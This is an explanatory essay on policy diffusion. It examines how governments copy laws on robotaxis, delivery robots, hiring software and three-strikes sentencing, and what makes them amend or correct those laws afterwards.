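In the United States, nobody can freeze robotaxi permits nationwide. NHTSA can oversee a recall of defective cars anywhere, but each state controls its own permits, if it has any. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered work zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. One strict state can therefore have a national effect if the company chooses to apply the correction elsewhere.

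When a national government corrects a rule, the change applies in every city, including those that would never have acted on their own. As with preemption, the drawback is that no city keeps a different rule for comparison.

### Who sees the results

Chinese regulators probably receive more data on robotaxis than most American states do. Shenzhen's law, for example, requires cars to record at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure and to send data to the government platform. Officials can also share what they learn in closed meetings like the one in April.

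The public sees much less. On 2 April Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish what it found. By early September Apollo Go's cars had returned to parts of the city, but the company still had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily (2026). The cars were running mainly on simpler suburban roads, and a good record there would overstate how well they would do downtown. When California's DMV suspended Cruise in 2023, it published its reasons, so officials in other states could judge them.

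The figures that do appear are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports more than 220 million kilometres of testing nationwide, but Baidu alone claims more than 350 million kilometres of automated driving. Baidu's total includes driving in foreign cities and probably paid service, so both figures may be correct, but neither measures how often the cars crashed or got stuck.

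Gaps in the Chinese evidence weaken any comparison with the United States. Reports of the permit freezes rely mainly on anonymous officials, and many of the national figures come from state media. Local officials have reason to report success, and in April the ministries asked them to review themselves. China may be correcting or overlooking more mistakes than outsiders can see. Most American states don't publish much either, so California makes the United States look more open than it is.

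Beijing's plans still depend on these reports. In September the industry ministry said it would extend its approval pilots to motorway driving, automated parking and deliveries, and use the lessons to revise laws and standards, according to Cui (2026) in *Science and Technology Daily*. By mid-October one fleet of Level 3 cars in the first pilots had covered more than 150,000 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026).

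### When the national law comes first

Germany and Britain passed national laws before their cities had developed many rules of their own. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows Level 4 vehicles in regular service. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it will run. A person must supervise each vehicle remotely and be able to switch it off. The federal authority also grants test permits. In 2026, Momenta became the first Chinese company to receive one for Level 4 testing throughout Germany (Huang 2026, *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*).

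German cities therefore have less to copy from one another. A flaw in the national law affects the whole country, but parliament can fix it with a single amendment. The law also required the transport ministry to evaluate it after the end of 2023, while most American robotaxi laws included no such requirement.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local government a veto that Austin lacks. National officials authorise the vehicles and license the companies that run them without a driver, but a company that wants a permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. An authority could keep robotaxis out of its area, or agree to them on terms that others might learn from.

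The act also requires the government to monitor authorised vehicles and publish a yearly report, and it creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn lessons without assigning blame. Much of the act depends on regulations that ministers planned to finish by the second half of 2027, so it has only a short track record.

Britain requires authorised vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which sounds much like China's new standard. Neither country necessarily copied the other, because United Nations vehicle rules already used similar wording. China also helped lead the work on the UN's global regulation for automated driving, published in June 2026, so it has helped write a template for other countries.

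### Toronto acts alone

Toronto's council banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021, when no national government was running trials. The city's accessibility advisory committee had asked for the ban because of the danger to people with limited mobility or sight, older people and children. A local company, Tiny Mile, was already delivering food with small pink robots. The council meant the ban to last until the province of Ontario set up a pilot.

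Disabled residents in Toronto had a direct route to the people deciding on the ban, unlike the wheelchair users in Pennsylvania, whose complaints came up against state law. Toronto acted before large fleets arrived, when a ban was still easy to impose. But a city without delivery robots can't collect collision reports or count blocked ramps, so a city that copies Toronto is relying on its judgment about the risk. To learn whether stricter conditions would have been enough, it would need records from a place that allowed the robots.

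## How often do governments fix laws they copied, and what makes a fix more likely?

Most laws on delivery robots and hiring software are less than ten years old, and few governments have measured their effects. Laws on crime, welfare and health are older, but even with these, political scientists know much more about how laws spread than about what happens to them afterwards.

How often governments fix a law depends on what counts as a fix. Repeal seems uncommon. The main database that DellaVigna and Kim used covers more than 700 state policies, and its compilers did not record repeals because they are so rare. Amendment is more common, at least for famous laws. In 2018 an analysis for the New Mexico Legislature reported that most states with "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences for a third serious crime, had changed them since adoption, sometimes extensively. But an amendment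 isn't always a correction, and several states amended their robot laws only to allow heavier robots.

### Time to watch

Shipan and Volden argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021) that good policies spread and bad ones fall away only if states learn from one another. Learning requires experiments that other states can observe, enough time to see the results, and policymakers with the expertise and incentive to act on them. Without these, states tend to compete, imitate or give in to pressure, and bad policies can spread just as well. They define a good policy as one whose benefits exceed its costs, that achieves its goals, or that follows best practice.

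They use the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to show why time matters. California ordered its residents to stay at home in March 2020, and 38 states had statewide orders by 2 April, a little over two weeks later. Nobody could have known by then how well the orders worked or what form they should take.

Mask mandates spread more slowly. Only a few states had one in April, and Ohio quickly withdrew its mandate when the public objected. Over the next few months, governors could compare states with and without mandates. One study estimated that the mandates in 15 states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases. By August most states had a mandate, including some that had earlier opposed one.

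The comparison is suggestive, but the politics changed along with the evidence. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that prominent Republicans began to endorse masks that June, which made a mandate less risky for Republican governors. Delivery robot laws spread more like the stay-at-home orders, although there was no emergency. Three states had voted to copy Virginia's law before it took effect.

Evidence may influence state policy less now that party politics matters more. DellaVigna and Kim sorted policies that economists had evaluated into effective ones and ineffective ones (those with no benefit, mixed results or harm). In recent decades, party politics has helped predict which states adopted policies of each type. This doesn't prove legislators ignored the evidence, because many of the evaluations probably appeared after the states had acted.

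### What copying does to a law

Hansen and colleagues, whose comparison of 12 policies showed that thinly staffed legislatures copy more, also estimated how much more. They scored nearly 400 bills from 0 to 100 for similarity to the closest earlier law. Their model predicts that a bill in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower than one in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. With another index of professionalism, the gap is 14 points. Spending on staff seemed to matter more than legislators' pay or session length, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the model used weaker assumptions.

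Copying also increased with the years since a policy's first adoption. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as states experimenting at first and then settling on common terms. But similarity scores can't show whether those terms were the best or just the most familiar.

Having few staff matters less when a legislature adapts a complicated law. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) studied 18 policies that spread between 1983 and 2014 and found that states rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex ones about as much as well-resourced legislatures did. This may help explain why phrases from Virginia's short robot law appear unchanged in other states' laws, while Texas and Connecticut, which started from much the same AI bill as Colorado, ended up with very different laws.

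There is some evidence that copying makes laws less effective, though rewriting a law doesn't necessarily improve it. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell Jr. studied three policies that all or nearly all states have adopted: laws against bullying, bans on vaping by young people, and a model law to encourage organ donation. They measured how much of each state's text came from elsewhere, then compared the laws' results using federal surveys and counts of registered donors. Jansa told Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, that copied laws were about 12% less successful but still better than no law.

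If a tailored law kept 1,000 teenagers from vaping, then on the simplest reading a copied one would keep about 880 from vaping. Jansa suggested that legislators who copy a law skip the negotiations in which local groups spot problems and come to support it. Another possibility is that states with thinly staffed legislatures also have thinly staffed agencies, which would carry out any law less well. Hardly anyone opposes the goals of the three policies, so the 12% figure may not apply to laws on which companies and pedestrians disagree.

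Some copied flaws are simple mistakes. In 2014 Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill. In Indiana the problem came from combining two borrowed provisions in a religious freedom law. One defined corporations as people, and the other let defendants invoke religious freedom in cases that did not involve the government. Together they gave businesses room to discriminate legally against gay and transgender customers. Legislators passed a correction soon after passing the law.

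Both errors were easy to see, and Indiana's caused a national controversy. When a robot law doesn't require crash reports, the flaw is much harder to notice, because the missing reports can't be used as evidence that they are needed.

### Bills written for them

The model bill that contained Missouri's error came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative legislators and companies. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published a two-year investigation of model bills. The newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found that at least 10,000 bills over eight years were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of those became law. The search missed bills that borrowed an idea but reworded it.

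Identical wording can also have innocent explanations. Most bills on opioids share a standard definition, and seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin looked only at model bills from business. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from these models between 1995 and 2013, about 0.8% of all bills introduced, and enacted 1,573 of them, about 0.7% of all bills enacted. About 15% of the derived bills became law, close to the rate of roughly 17% for all bills. The advantage of these models seems to come from volume, since a group with a finished draft can have it introduced in dozens of states.

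Consistent with this, Hansen and colleagues found that states were more likely to adopt a policy when an interest group had written a model for it, and that the resulting laws scored about nine points higher for similarity.

Model bills also make it harder for legislators to follow up on a law, because a sponsor who doesn't know that other states have the same law has no reason to ask how it is working there. The journalists interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill themselves. One Pennsylvania representative was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 such bills.

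People can disagree about whether a model bill is flawed. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act requires people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they sue a company. The process can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Legislators introduced the act in at least 32 states, and 12 passed it. A lawyer who testified for it said that it only changed the timing of a claim and put no new burden on patients. The act probably works as its insurer supporters intended, so they have no reason to ask for changes.

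### Who blocks a repair

The best study of what happens to copied laws after adoption concerns three-strikes laws. Washington's voters passed the first one in 1993, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Three Strikes and You're Out*, and 24 states had one by the end of 1995. Two years was too little time to learn whether the laws reduced crime.

*Rapid Diffusion and Policy Reform* (Karch and Cravens, 2014) found that different factors influenced whether states adopted the laws and whether they later modified them. Conservative states were more likely to adopt, especially those with larger African-American populations. States with high rates of violent crime were no more likely to adopt than others.

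States used their three-strikes laws very differently. In Washington, planners expected the law to apply to between 40 and 75 people a year, or at least 120 in three years. The Office of Justice Programs' *Three Strikes and You're Out* reported that the state's prisons had admitted only 85 after more than three years. In some other states, the laws lengthened thousands of people's sentences.

Cravens and Karch (2015), in *States are less likely to reform "three strikes" laws*, found that states were more likely to modify these laws if their neighbours had already done so or if their own finances were poor. Ideology still mattered, but less than when states adopted the laws, partly because some conservative groups had begun to oppose long sentences. The main obstacles were private prison companies and prison officers' unions, which had a financial interest in keeping prisons full. Reform was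 especially unlikely in states that used the law heavily and had many private prisons or an officers' union. It was also less likely in states that combined heavy use with a relatively large African-American population.

A flaw in a heavily used law also affects more people, so the flawed laws that do the most damage could be among the hardest to change.

In California, the prison officers' union helped pay for the signature drive that put the three-strikes law on the ballot in 1994. The law survived several attempts at reform over the next 18 years. In 2012 voters, rather than the legislature, corrected it by approving Proposition 36, which limited life sentences to people whose third crime was serious or violent.

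The evidence comes from only about two dozen states, and those with strong prison unions may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, it supports the idea that a rule becomes hard to change once people have arranged their business around it. Delivery robot companies have similar reasons to defend a rule that suits them, but unlike prison companies, they also want to change the rules that hold them back. That would explain why weight limits changed within three years while the rules on blocked ramps hardly did.

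### Learning from someone else's failure

A policy's failure in one state can also make other states more likely to drop it, as Volden found for welfare-to-work rules. He counted a policy as failing if it did not get welfare recipients into jobs, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty.

The University of Virginia's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures* describes the limits of this effect. Conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states. States learned from failures elsewhere "only if they have highly professional state legislatures", according to Volden. The study compared legislatures that paid members almost $100,000 a year with those that paid less than $10,000. Its abstract makes the weaker claim that learning was more common in professional legislatures.

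Volden named Virginia as a state whose part-time "citizen" legislature misses such lessons. Virginia also wrote the first delivery robot law, and rewrote it only three years later when larger companies wanted to use heavier machines. A part-time legislature can evidently amend a law quickly when a lobbyist asks, but it is probably much worse at finding problems on its own.

Professional legislatures may therefore both copy less and be better able to notice when a law they copied has gone wrong. Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility that these advantages work against each other, because a legislature that can monitor and revise a law later takes less risk by copying it now. Their results don't support this, since professional legislatures copied less even when a model bill was available.

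Courts can do some of this monitoring for a state. According to a 2016 LSE research summary, a legislator can copy wording that federal courts have upheld and avoid wording they have struck down. This helps legislators who have no staff, because rulings are public and clear. But courts decide whether a law is constitutional, not whether it works, so a robot law could be upheld even if it leaves wheelchair users stuck at the curb.

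### Better copies, old originals

Laws on living wills, in which people say in advance what medical treatment they would refuse, show another way a law can improve. A legislator proposed the first such law in Florida in 1967, according to the dissertation *Morality and Mortality*. California's legislature defeated a bill in 1974 and passed one in 1976, months after a widely reported court case about a young woman on a ventilator. Other states followed.

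Henry Glick and Scott Hays studied these laws in 1991. According to Hansen and colleagues, they argued that such laws become more comprehensive over time, as later states learn from earlier ones and add provisions. Jill Clark had suggested instead in 1985 that later adopters would be more cautious than pioneers and pass narrower laws. Hays later found that states with a greater need for a policy tended to adopt less comprehensive versions of it than the pioneers had.

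Even if later laws are better, the older ones may not have improved. If ten states pass a living-will law with four safeguards, and ten more pass one with eight a decade later, the average rises from four to six, but the first ten states still have their original law. A study that compares laws in the order of adoption would show steady progress. To find out whether any government corrected a mistake, researchers also have to track amendments to the early laws.

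An official drafting body can help the early states catch up. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for all the states to consider, approved a uniform act on health-care decisions in 1993 and a modernised version in 2023, as *The living will system in mainland China* recounts in its background on American law. A state with an outdated statute could adopt the new version with little drafting work. But 30 years passed between the two versions. The commission also wrote the 2019 act on "automated driving providers", and a similar delay could leave that act outdated, because robotaxis are changing much faster than living wills.

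### Making legislators look again

Governments can also write a law so that somebody has to review it. They can require reports, set an expiry date, start with a pilot, or give an agency the power to change the details.

Reporting duties have the most direct support. In *Mea Culpa?*, James (2021) compared failed juvenile justice policies in Texas and Washington to find out when officials admit failure. She argues that they do so only if the state can gather data, so a legislature with excellent policy analysts could still miss a failure if nobody collects the figures. Two states are a small basis for a general rule, and James does not claim that data alone is enough. But her argument fits the welfare study, in which every state counted the people on its rolls. It also fits New York City's hiring law, where the city waited for complaints and missed potential violations that state auditors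 later found.

The reports also need to come from someone with a reason to be accurate, and Cruise had no such reason after its 2023 crash. Reporting requirements therefore work better if officials can check the reports against police records or hospital data.

If legislators do nothing, a flawed rule normally stays in force, but one with a sunset clause expires. Suppose a chamber has 100 members, of whom 40 like a robot law as it is, 30 want it to protect pedestrians better, and 30 don't care. If the law has no expiry date, the reformers need 21 of the indifferent members to reach the 51 votes required to change it. If it is due to expire, its supporters need 11 more votes to renew it. That gives the reformers some leverage, because supporters may accept a repair in exchange for the reformers' votes. But if the indifferent members usually vote for whatever is simplest, they will renew the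 law unchanged.

Legislatures let some laws with expiry dates lapse and make others permanent. Congress let its ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, ten years after passing it. When 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Several later suspended or repealed theirs, partly because the reviews took so much staff time. Legislatures with few staff most need a reminder to revisit their laws, but they may be the least able to review them properly.

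Expiry dates can also deter investment. The federal tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 2001 and of 2003, and companies installed about three-quarters less capacity in the year after each lapse. The effect on robots would probably be smaller, since wind farms depended on the credit for their profits and can't be moved. When Glendale paused delivery robots, Serve took its machines to nearby areas. A company deciding where to build a factory or a large depot would have more reason to worry about an expiry date.

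A harder objection to answer is that expiry dates favour lobbies. Each renewal is another chance to ask for changes, and companies are much more likely than pedestrians to have someone at the hearing. Expiry can also remove the wrong clause. Colorado's new AI law has no end date, but the attorney general's yearly reports on its enforcement do, so legislators will lose their main source of evidence while the law stays in force.

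Pilots create the observable experiments that Shipan and Volden call for, and one with an end date, such as Chicago's, also forces a decision. But a pilot helps only if companies take part and officials pay attention to the results. Maryland's robot pilot attracted one applicant, and Chicago cited Pittsburgh's pilot as a success although the Pittsburgh robots had hardly delivered anything. A pilot is more useful if the government decides beforehand what result would end it, such as a certain number of blocked ramps per thousand deliveries, because otherwise officials can call almost any outcome a success.

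When lawmakers let an agency write the details of a law, the agency can change them without a new statute. California's motor vehicle department has updated its 2014 robotaxi rules at least twice. New York City's consumer department could similarly have widened its definition of a hiring tool, but it has not changed the rule since 2023. The California agency receives crash reports and regularly deals with robotaxi companies, while the New York agency had no expertise in AI and received few complaints.

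Delegating the details of a law to an agency makes them easier to change but doesn't give the agency a reason to change them. The agency also needs people to do the work, and Colorado budgeted for less than one full-time employee to handle its new AI law in the first year. Delegation isn't always necessary, since Ohio's legislature raised the state's weight limit for delivery robots twice in 2021.
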